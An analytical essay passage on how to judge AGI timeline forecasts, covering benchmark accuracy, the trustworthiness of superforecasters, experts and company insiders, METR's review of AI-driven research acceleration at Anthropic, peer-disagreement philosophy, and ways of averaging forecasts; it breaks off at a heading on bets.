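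In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be luck. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI to take decades. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has long timelines for this reason. Lifland has short ones, and much of their disagreement is about how much we can infer from benchmarks.

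McCluskey made a similar observation about the tournament in the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes. The experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar forecasts for the three language benchmarks, though the experts evidently assigned more probability to very high scores. McCluskey suspected that much of their disagreement about AI risk was over whether high scores indicated general intelligence or training for narrow tasks.

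The tournament's most accurate participants also disagreed about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found near-zero correlations between accuracy on the settled questions and estimates of risk by 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, add that people who were very worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their beliefs when no embarrassing result is likely soon. This could also apply to people who confidently put AGI many decades away.

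Benchmark results count against anyone who predicted different ones. People who expected long timelines because they thought language models would never do well on a certain kind of problem have lost that reason if models now do well on it. Forecasters seem to think the results matter too. In spring 2026, members of the expert panel expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

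Benchmarks are only weakly linked to AGI, mainly because their tasks are tidier than real work. RE-Bench has only seven problems, each with clear feedback, whereas AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A high score is useful information, but Epoch AI warns that it doesn't show that AI can automate research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but become more useful only at the slower rate predicted by people with long timelines.

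The writer Richard Hanania made a similar distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* in November 2026. He thinks that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, which makes it more puzzling that economic growth has not taken off and few people have lost their jobs. The lack of large economic effects so far counts against anyone who expected them by now, but less against Todd, who wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Revenue has grown faster than even the AI Digest respondents expected, so customers evidently find AI more useful than one would guess from the slow economic growth.

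Forecasts of AI's use at work could test the link more directly. Tetlock and Karger report that the median expert on the panel expects AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time of the forecast. If benchmark progress leads quickly to useful work, AI should reach that figure before 2030. The first result slightly supports this. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual share at 5.7%.

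## Whether experts, superforecasters or company insiders deserve more trust

Few people can audit a forecaster's model, and nobody has a long record of forecasting AGI, so most readers judge a forecast partly by who made it. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts on other questions, AI researchers know the technology, and company staff see systems that outsiders cannot. These advantages are real, but none has been shown to make someone good at predicting when AGI will arrive.

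### How far forecasting skill reaches

Tetlock first became known for showing how badly experts forecast. From the 1980s he collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics. On average they did little better than chance, and simple rules such as extending the current trend beat them. Specialists were no better in their own field than well-informed people from other fields. Accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead.

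Superforecasters came out of Tetlock's later work. In a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, his team found volunteers who did well year after year. Most questions were about politics and economics, and most had answers within about a year. A forecast of AGI in the 2040s is about technology and covers a much longer period than any question in that tournament.

Expertise can improve some long-range forecasts. Tetlock and others scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Forecasting AGI may be more like forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, since people build AGI on purpose and a specialist can recognise some of the steps. But nuclear specialists could study several countries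 that had already built the weapons, and AGI has no such precedents.

Some of the habits that make superforecasters accurate may hurt them when they forecast AI. They tend to start from base rates and expect things to stay much as they are. This approach works well for most political questions, but it worked badly for the AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament.

### The two groups change places

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked both groups when very capable AI will arrive, once in the 2022 tournament and again in a survey that it published in June 2026. These are the median dates:

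| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| 2026: AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it comes this century | 2047 | 2050 |

Superforecasters expected to wait 14 years longer than experts did in 2022, but three years less in 2026. The milestones and the people differed between the two years, so these results don't show that superforecasters moved their date 13 years earlier. But anyone who cites superforecasters as more cautious than experts is relying on an old result.

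The 2026 dates are also earlier than unconditional forecasts would be, because they assume the milestone arrives this century. A superforecaster might give the milestone an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. The overall probability that it arrives by 2047 is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so this person's unconditional median is later than 2047.

Both groups answered in April and May, months before the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. Part of the roughly twenty-year gap comes from the definitions. An AI could do all of a laboratory's research before it beats the best lawyers, accountants and editors, and the word "every" means the date depends on the slowest occupation. But people at the AI Futures Project would expect the other occupations to follow quickly, so part of the gap is a real disagreement.

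### What insiders know and what they want

AI researchers can judge whether a method is likely to work, but their training gives them little practice in forecasting, and their survey answers changed between 2047 and 2116 depending on the wording. Company staff have the advantage of using models months before the public does, and with far more computing power. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and then went on at the old rate. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could think it did.

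Company staff also have money and careers at stake, but it isn't obvious which way this pushes them. Fast progress attracts investors and recruits, but it also attracts regulators and can trigger a company's safety commitments. Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. A company in this position has reasons both to exaggerate progress and to play it down, so readers can't correct for its bias by always shifting its forecasts a few years in the same direction.

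People also choose their employers partly by what they already believe. Suppose 10% of engineers expect AGI within five years, and they are nine times as likely as other engineers to join an AGI company. Half the company's engineers will then expect AGI within five years before they have seen anything secret. To find out how inside knowledge affects their forecasts, we would need to know how those forecasts changed after they joined.

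This doesn't make them wrong. People who believed early that larger models would keep improving had good reason to join these companies, and they were right about the models. The same selection affects other groups. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away is unlikely to spend a career on AI safety, and someone who finds the subject silly is unlikely to join a forecasting panel about it.

Some sceptics would rather not rely on testimony at all. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, writes that people who regard AI as a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. Anyone can check market indicators, but they say little about a system that a company uses only to improve its next one. (Sceptics have sponsors as well. Hanania's post carries an advertisement from Mechanize, whose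 co-founder Ege Erdil has long timelines. That is no evidence that the sponsor influenced him, but readers who discount every interested party would have to discount this one.)

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important inside evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between mid-August and late October, four METR researchers went through Anthropic's records and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently the company trained its models, staff numbers, computing budgets and internal surveys. Brinsa (2026) says in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the researchers neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

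The main public evidence is an index from Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score. Anthropic has its own version. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models rose on this index before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models.

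The comparison with other companies matters because Anthropic's progress may have been slow before it sped up. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic's index had been rising by 8 points a year while the best models in the industry rose by 11, and Anthropic's then rose by 15 a year. Its new rate would be 1.9 times its old one, but only 1.4 times the industry's. METR acknowledged that a slow period before late 2025 could make the acceleration look larger than it was.

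Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The conclusion applies to "well-specified tasks", which have clear goals and results that someone can grade, and it rests on evidence that the public cannot see.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its researchers guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very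 loose evidence.

METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that might stop the acceleration within a year, and found no significant ones. But its researchers changed their minds about this several times as they learned more, and they say they are not confident in their conclusion.

Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR had the right to tell readers about the removal and which conclusions depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

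### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

The cause of faster AI progress matters more for timelines than the speed does. If better AI is speeding up AI research, each improvement could speed up the next. But if the speedup came only from Anthropic hiring more people and buying more chips, progress will slow down when it can't keep increasing its spending.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's estimate would imply. Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast, now works at METR, but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps:

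1. Training compute did not speed up, so algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With the same computing power, doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
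3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes still more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold.

Cotra notes that the calculated speed-up is surprisingly close to the 12-fold figure from the staff polls. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation could easily have given four or twenty, and METR gave the polls little weight.

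The second step also assumes that Anthropic's computing power for experiments did not grow faster than before. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it probably did. A company whose researchers can suddenly try many more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. In Cotra's formula, if computing power for experiments also doubles relative to its old trend, doubling progress takes only twice the labour instead of four times.

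Tadepalli uses a similar formula, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this objection, since a company can spend more on experiments without growing its final training runs any faster.

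Even if AI caused the extra spending, a forecaster has to treat that spending differently from an improvement in the AI itself, because Anthropic can run more copies of a better AI as soon as it has one, while more computing power requires chips, electricity and money. If Tadepalli is right, the feedback loop is weaker than METR's 80% suggests and easier for a government to restrain.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a related finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. His main objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. In data from inside two other companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible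 tasks. Benchmark trends imply task lengths 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

A constant 33-fold gap would not overturn the forecasts, but it would delay them by about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam therefore puts more weight on growth, and finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. This is good evidence against treating benchmark horizons as a measure of useful work, but weaker evidence against METR's estimate, which concerns a different company and does not cover messy tasks.

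### Who changed their forecasts

People who already worried about AI reacted strongly. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project revised their expectations, as did the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, went furthest. He saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

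Zvi made only minor changes to his forecast. He points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and that company staff had been warning about this for months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks why anyone needed METR in order to believe them. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting.

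Unlike Anthropic, METR was not preparing to sell shares to the public, so its agreement added support that another statement from Anthropic could not. But Zvi is right that it should have added little for anyone who already half believed the company.

The reactions are weak evidence because the people who reacted know each other. Mother Jones describes the AI safety community as a small world and mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments in her essay, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for help with the modelling. They had all read the same redacted document, so if five people change their forecasts after reading it, outsiders have five opinions about one new piece of evidence.

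The result surprised people who shared this outlook, though, which would be unusual if they had just been looking for confirmation of their fears. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Trusting evidence that nobody else can check

How much the assessment should change an outsider's view depends on how likely METR was to report a doubling if there hadn't been one. Suppose a reader initially sees a 30% chance that AI is greatly speeding up Anthropic's progress, and thinks METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if this were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The assessment then raises the reader's probability to 63%. If the reader puts the chance of a false alarm at 50% instead, the probability rises only to 41%.

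METR's record suggests that it doesn't just repeat what Anthropic tells it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. One of its complaints was that Anthropic had relied on a small, badly framed staff survey.

The autumn review found a discrepancy that no outsider could have seen. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version of the same document, in which Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public version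 understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

An independent evaluator can therefore make it harder for a company's public statements to differ from its internal views, but it doesn't remove the need for trust. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models. It can study the companies only with their permission, which gives it a reason not to offend them. Anthropic is now giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, though Mother Jones remarks that the arrangement is still far from the independence of bank examiners.

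METR's criticisms of Anthropic count against that worry, but they don't rule out a different bias. In both reviews METR thought the company was too reassuring, which we would expect from an honest evaluator that found real problems, but also from one whose staff are inclined to see danger. The best test would be to have a second team with different views, perhaps including economists who doubt that AI is transforming research, read the same unredacted material. If that team also arrived at a figure near two, shared assumptions would be a poor explanation.

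Companies could also publish more. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has released its month-by-month success rates for tasks of different lengths. Zvi thinks the access was worth the redactions, but also supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that legislators could read the details without revealing them to its competitors.

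Some secret evidence also has public consequences. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the old rate and keeps releasing them, its public models should gain about as much on Epoch AI's index in a year as they used to gain in two. Outsiders would be able to see a fall back to the old rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how to run such a test. It fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI ability and checked which curves best predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the cause was the arrival of reasoning models. Such a test can therefore confirm that progress is faster without showing that AI is doing the research.

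### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with all these groups. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of questions about future events. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that also includes people.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team, objects to comparisons of this kind. It sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest in the result. But a benchmark does need many questions with quick, clear answers, and these suit software, which can read far more than a person can and doesn't tire. A client who asks whether a new technology will matter in 2040 may first need help deciding what to ask, and such a benchmark doesn't test that.

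An AI forecaster has no shares to sell or career to protect, but its makers do. It also learned about AGI largely from the same papers, surveys and blog posts that shaped human opinion. If several AI systems agree on a date for AGI, their agreement may only reflect what those sources have in common.

AI forecasters, however, are much easier to examine than people. A researcher can ask one system about "tasks" and a fresh copy about "occupations", and see whether its dates differ by decades as the human ones did. Researchers could also ask a system trained only on text from before 2020 about 2026, which would test a six-year forecast in an afternoon. Later information can leak into the training data, and a system limited to old text may forecast worse than current ones, but the test would still give some evidence about longer forecasts, where superforecasters have almost no record.

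No test of this kind has shown that skill at short-term questions carries over to forecasting AGI. The systems, like superforecasters, earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known soon afterwards. If they match superforecasters on those questions, they could also share their weakness, which in 2022 was underestimating AI progress.

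## How to weigh forecasters who reject each other's methods

Suppose one forecaster extrapolates trends in AI and gives AGI by 2035 an 80% chance. Another thinks those trends are no guide to AGI and gives it 5%. Both are intelligent, honest and well informed, and neither finds the other's arguments convincing. Philosophers disagree about how much two such people should change their minds, and anyone who listens to both has to decide how to combine their estimates.

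### When an equal disagrees

Two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 per person and the other gets $45. In past disagreements they were right equally often, and neither is tired or drunk. David Christensen argues in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011) that each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. Philosophers call such friends, who are equally well informed and equally likely to be right, epistemic peers. On the equal weight view, peers should give each other's opinions as much weight as their own.

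The philosopher Adam Elga defends this view by asking what would happen if people could favour their own answers. Suppose you were 70% confident of being right each time a peer disagreed with you. After a hundred disagreements, you would think you had been right about 70 times and conclude that you were the better judge, even though nobody had checked any of the answers.

Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), rejects the view that peers who disagree should give each other's opinions equal weight, because it ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of some event. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while a peer misreads it and says 80%. Equal weighting moves both to 50%, but Kelly thinks the person who reasoned correctly has less reason to move. If two people instead misread the evidence as supporting 70% and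 90%, they would settle on 80%, and under the equal weight view their high confidence would become reasonable just because they had compared estimates. Kelly thinks people should weigh the original evidence together with each other's opinions.

Christensen replies that splitting the difference is the right response to one piece of evidence, the peer's disagreement, but doesn't excuse earlier mistakes. The person who said 80% should still go back and read the evidence properly. Kelly is probably right that good reasoning should carry some weight, but this doesn't help the two AGI forecasters much, since each believes the other reasoned badly.

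### Judging an opponent on neutral ground

Christensen's argument depends on a condition he calls Independence, which requires you to judge how reliable an opponent's belief is without relying on the reasoning behind your own view of the disputed question. Without this condition, someone who thinks AGI is far away could dismiss any number of experts as unreliable just because they think it is near.

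The friends at the restaurant can easily meet this condition, because their record at arithmetic doesn't depend on tonight's bill. The AGI forecasters have much less evidence that they both accept. The one who extrapolates trends would point to accurate forecasts of benchmark scores, but the other denies that this accuracy is relevant to AGI. If they set aside everything they dispute, they know little more than that both are clever and sincere.

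Elga discusses a similar case, in which Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about many related moral and factual questions. He thinks Ann has no opinion of Beth's reliability that is separate from those disputes, so she need not treat Beth as a peer. Christensen answers that Ann still knows Beth to be intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He then compares two rules for using what remains:

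- Move towards your opponent unless you have independent reason to think yourself more reliable.
- Move towards your opponent only as far as you have independent reason to think the two of you equally reliable.

When the forecasters share little neutral ground, the first rule requires a large change of view and the second a small one. Christensen prefers the second, because under the first a stranger in a foil hat who disputed nearly everything you believe could force you to doubt nearly all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leans the other way, suggesting that if you can't tell which of you is better placed to judge, you should probably respond as you would to a peer. The two AGI forecasters might therefore meet near the middle or hardly move, depending on which rule they follow, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

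*Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* points out that the equal weight view becomes trivial if you can reject someone as a peer whenever they reject reasoning you find compelling.

Repeated disagreement can sometimes be evidence that the other forecaster is unreliable. Christensen imagines that 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time and the other 1% are right only 1% of the time, and that you know yours is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on one true-or-false question, your confidence in your answer should fall from 98% to about 60%. But if the two almanacs disagree on 17 unrelated questions in a row, the stranger almost certainly has a bad one, and you can trust yours again. AGI forecasters can seldom use this argument, because 17 disagreements about AI may all come from a single assumption about how fast it will improve.

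The problem gets worse when people disagree about how to handle disagreement. If you believe in splitting the difference and a peer doesn't, your own rule requires you to become less confident in it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this makes a fully conciliatory view incoherent, and recommends moving toward peers' views on many subjects but not on disagreement itself. His reason doesn't justify the same exemption for a forecaster's favourite method, because someone can doubt trend extrapolation without being incoherent.

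### Is the disagreement too deep for argument?

Robert Fogelin claimed in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that argument cannot resolve some disagreements. As Aikin and Talisse explain in *Deep Disagreements*, he reasoned that argument can succeed only if people share a background of beliefs, values and ways of resolving disputes, and people in a deep disagreement do not.

In disputes about AGI timelines, some people demand a scored record and others demand an explanation, but the disputants have often changed each other's minds. titotal thought the *AI 2027* model had no sound basis, but both sides accepted the arithmetic, and the model's makers accepted titotal's correction to their code and moved their date by nine months. Chugg and Masrani reject probabilities for AGI, but they attacked Alexander's use of 50% by showing that it led to inconsistent answers, an objection he could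 recognise too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can build a track record of forecasting AI milestones, and Deutsch likes prediction markets because they reward knowledge.

Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, argues that people don't need to share beliefs about a topic to argue about it productively. They do need certain procedural commitments and skills, which are harder to maintain when their beliefs differ greatly. Most people who argue about timelines meet that standard, since they answer objections, check calculations and sometimes admit mistakes.

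Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, distinguishes two readings of Fogelin. The first is that people in a deep disagreement lack the common ground to argue at all, which is plainly untrue of timeline disputes. The second is that they have no rational way to resolve their disagreement. That may be true of the part of the dispute about whether accuracy over a year or two is evidence of accuracy about AGI. More short-run scores can't settle this, because the disputants disagree about what the scores mean. But they could check whether people who forecast other technologies well over one year also did well over twenty. If so, a sceptic would have to explain why AGI is different.

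### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Most people can't examine every argument about AI, so they defer to someone. Ben Garfinkel's June 2022 post *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Yudkowsky had recently written that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought this frightened many readers mainly because Yudkowsky had written it. The post is about risk, but some of its evidence concerns timelines.

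Garfinkel gave six examples of what he considered overconfidence by Yudkowsky, including two predictions that clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010 and by 2020 at the latest.

The other examples are more debatable. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement building an AI that needed little computing power and could rewrite its own code. Garfinkel thought later progress, which took huge amounts of computing power and data, had made this look very unlikely. AI has since begun to speed up AI research, as Yudkowsky expected, though at companies with enormous computing budgets. Garfinkel also criticised two of Yudkowsky's arguments about AI risk, and complained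 that Yudkowsky had not publicly acknowledged this mixed record.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He later explained that reading old papers and mailing lists had given him the impression that a dramatic and overconfident prediction guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He wrote down the examples that came to mind, realised they might be unrepresentative, and added warnings instead of making a thorough count. A commenter objected that the two clearest failures came from the same early stage. Garfinkel had estimated about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something, and he did. He conceded that he had hardly explained how to weigh these failures against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject, which left his main conclusion poorly supported.

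The number of misses a critic can list is very weak evidence about a forecaster's accuracy. A forecaster who makes 40 independent predictions, each with an 80% chance of being right, has an 84% chance of at least six misses. One who is right only half the time will almost certainly have at least six. A critic's list of six misses therefore favours the lower accuracy rate by only about 1.2 to 1.

The content of the examples is better evidence. Few 20-year-olds conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then spend years trying to prevent it. Garfinkel also notes that this prediction closely resembles Yudkowsky's later one about AI. The earlier prediction supports the charge of overconfidence, which several of Yudkowsky's defenders accepted, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about AI.

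The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, one of Yudkowsky's defenders, replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who break new ground, and that many others have cleaner records only because they never made big claims. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but follow the general direction of his views more than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker need not be a reliable forecaster, since someone may be the first to take an idea seriously because they are overconfident, before there is enough evidence for it.

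Both points seem right, so a reader could look to Yudkowsky for ideas worth examining and to other people for probabilities. Ngo thinks the exact probabilities seldom matter much, but another researcher, Rohin Shah, pointed out that they can matter a great deal to someone who must make decisions now. The same is true of forecasts of when AGI will arrive. If a ten-year project will be useful only if AGI has not arrived by the time it ends, it is worth 14 times as much to a funder who puts the chance of AGI by then at 30% as to one who puts it at 95%.

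### First impressions and borrowed opinions

Ngo also distinguished a person's own impression from the view they reach after taking other people's opinions into account. If forecasters publish only the second, they end up deferring to people who were deferring to others.

For example, Anna studies the evidence and gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance. Omar's own impression is 20%, but he averages it with Anna's figure and announces 40%. Clara's impression is also 20%, but she averages it with Anna's and Omar's announced figures and announces 40% too. The announced figures average 47%, but the three impressions average 33%. Anna's impression has two thirds of the weight in the 47% average only because she spoke first.

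Forecasters can prevent this by giving one number for their impression and another for their overall view. People who combine forecasts should use the impressions, while the forecasters themselves should act on their overall views.

People's impressions are not independent if they were chosen for agreeing. One commenter defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that Nate Soares, the head of the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, held very similar views about AI risk. Another replied that someone who disagreed was unlikely to get that job. The weight of such agreement depends on how much more likely it is if Yudkowsky is right than if he is wrong. If a colleague would agree 95% of the time when Yudkowsky is right and 90% of the time when he is wrong, the agreement favours him by less than 1.1 to 1. If the figures for an outsider are 60% and 20%, the outsider's agreement favours him by 3 to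 1.

### Two ways to average 80% and 5%

In a footnote, Garfinkel suggests giving a lot of weight to the average view of smart people who have thought about AI risk, though he warns that people who worry about it may be more likely to study it. The simplest way to average forecasts is to add the probabilities and divide by the number of forecasters, which gives 42.5% for the two we started with.

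The other common method uses odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. 80% is odds of 4, and 5% is odds of 1/19. The geometric mean is the square root of their product:

√(4 × 1/19) ≈ 0.46

Converting back to a probability gives 0.46/1.46, or about 31%. The result is lower because 19 to 1 against is a more extreme opinion than 4 to 1 in favour.

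Averaging probabilities makes sense if one of the forecasters has the right method and you have no idea which. If you pick at random between a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 5% of the time, your chance of heads is the average, 42.5%. Averaging odds makes more sense if both forecasters are estimating the strength of the same evidence and their errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Forecasters who reject each other's methods seem closer to the first case, and those who use the same model with different inputs seem closer to the second.

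The methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both forecasters agree that a discovery is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't. After the discovery, their probabilities rise to 92% and 14%. The geometric mean rises to 58%, whether you update before or after combining them. But the simple average is 53% if the forecasters update first and 69% if you update the 42.5% yourself. The 69% is higher because the forecaster who said 80% also thought the discovery more likely, and so deserves more trust once it happens. Anyone who averages probabilities therefore has to adjust the weights as evidence arrives, in this case raising that forecaster's from 50% to 70%.

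A very confident forecaster has much more influence on the geometric mean, as these results show when the first forecaster stays at 80%:

| Second forecaster | Average probability | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.5% | 31% |
| 1% | 40.5% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 40% | 2% |

If one forecaster gives a probability of zero, the geometric mean of the group's forecasts is zero, whatever the others think. The simple average responds too little to low forecasts, and is nearly the same whether one forecaster says 1% or 0.01%.

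Combining forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds can also give a period more probability than any forecaster gave it. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035 and 90% by 2050, while another gives it 5% and 20%. The combined forecast is 22% by 2035 and 60% by 2050. That leaves 38% for the years between, though the forecasters gave those years only 30% and 15%.

Neither method can give a result outside the range of the original forecasts, although the forecasters' separate evidence sometimes justifies such a result. Christensen gives the example of someone who is 92% confident and learns that a peer is 91% confident. The peer's agreement is a reason to become more confident, but averaging would slightly lower the person's confidence.

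### People who give no number

Some of the most respected people in the debate, including Deutsch and Yudkowsky, have declined to give a probability for AGI by a particular year. The simplest response, leaving them out, limits the average to people who think such numbers are worth giving. This makes the combined forecast too early if those who refuse mostly expect AGI to take a long time, as Deutsch does, and too late if they mostly expect it soon, as Yudkowsky does.

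A reader could instead infer a range from what they have said. Deutsch's guess that people will be dealing with AI and not AGI "for a very long time yet" might suggest 1% to 10% by 2035. Someone who speaks as though AGI is near might mean 50% to 90%. The table adds one such person to the original two forecasters, with equal weight for all three:

| Treatment of the third person | Average probability | Geometric mean of odds |
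|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 42.5% | 31% |
| Infer 1% to 10% | 29% to 32% | 11% to 22% |
| Infer 50% to 90% | 45% to 58% | 37% to 55% |
| Allow anything from 0 to 100% | 28% to 62% | 0 to 100% |

Assigning one of three forecasters a probability of 10% instead of 1% raises the simple average by three percentage points but doubles the geometric mean. Anyone who infers a figure for a forecaster should therefore use a range and say who chose it, especially if that forecaster thinks no such figure is justified.

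The last row widens the result to a range, which avoids guessing what the third person believes. This is the most faithful way to include someone who has no estimate, but it only works with the simple average. It can also change a decision. A government that acts only if the whole range is above 40% would act on the original 42.5%, but not on 28% to 62%. One that acts if any part of the range is above 50% would act on the wider range, but not on the original figure.

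People who have to act together can also combine recommendations instead of probabilities. Ngo suggests working out what to do under each worldview, then negotiating a compromise that follows each one on the questions that matter most under it. Someone who refuses to give a probability could still take part. But the group would have to decide how much influence each worldview gets, and Shah points out that cutting one worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of all the resources.

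## Bets and joint studies between opponents

Opponents can test their forecasts, rather than just average them, by agreeing in advance on an observation that would support one and count against the other. Some have bet on the result, while others have worked together to find out which observations would change their minds.

### Two bets on what AI can do

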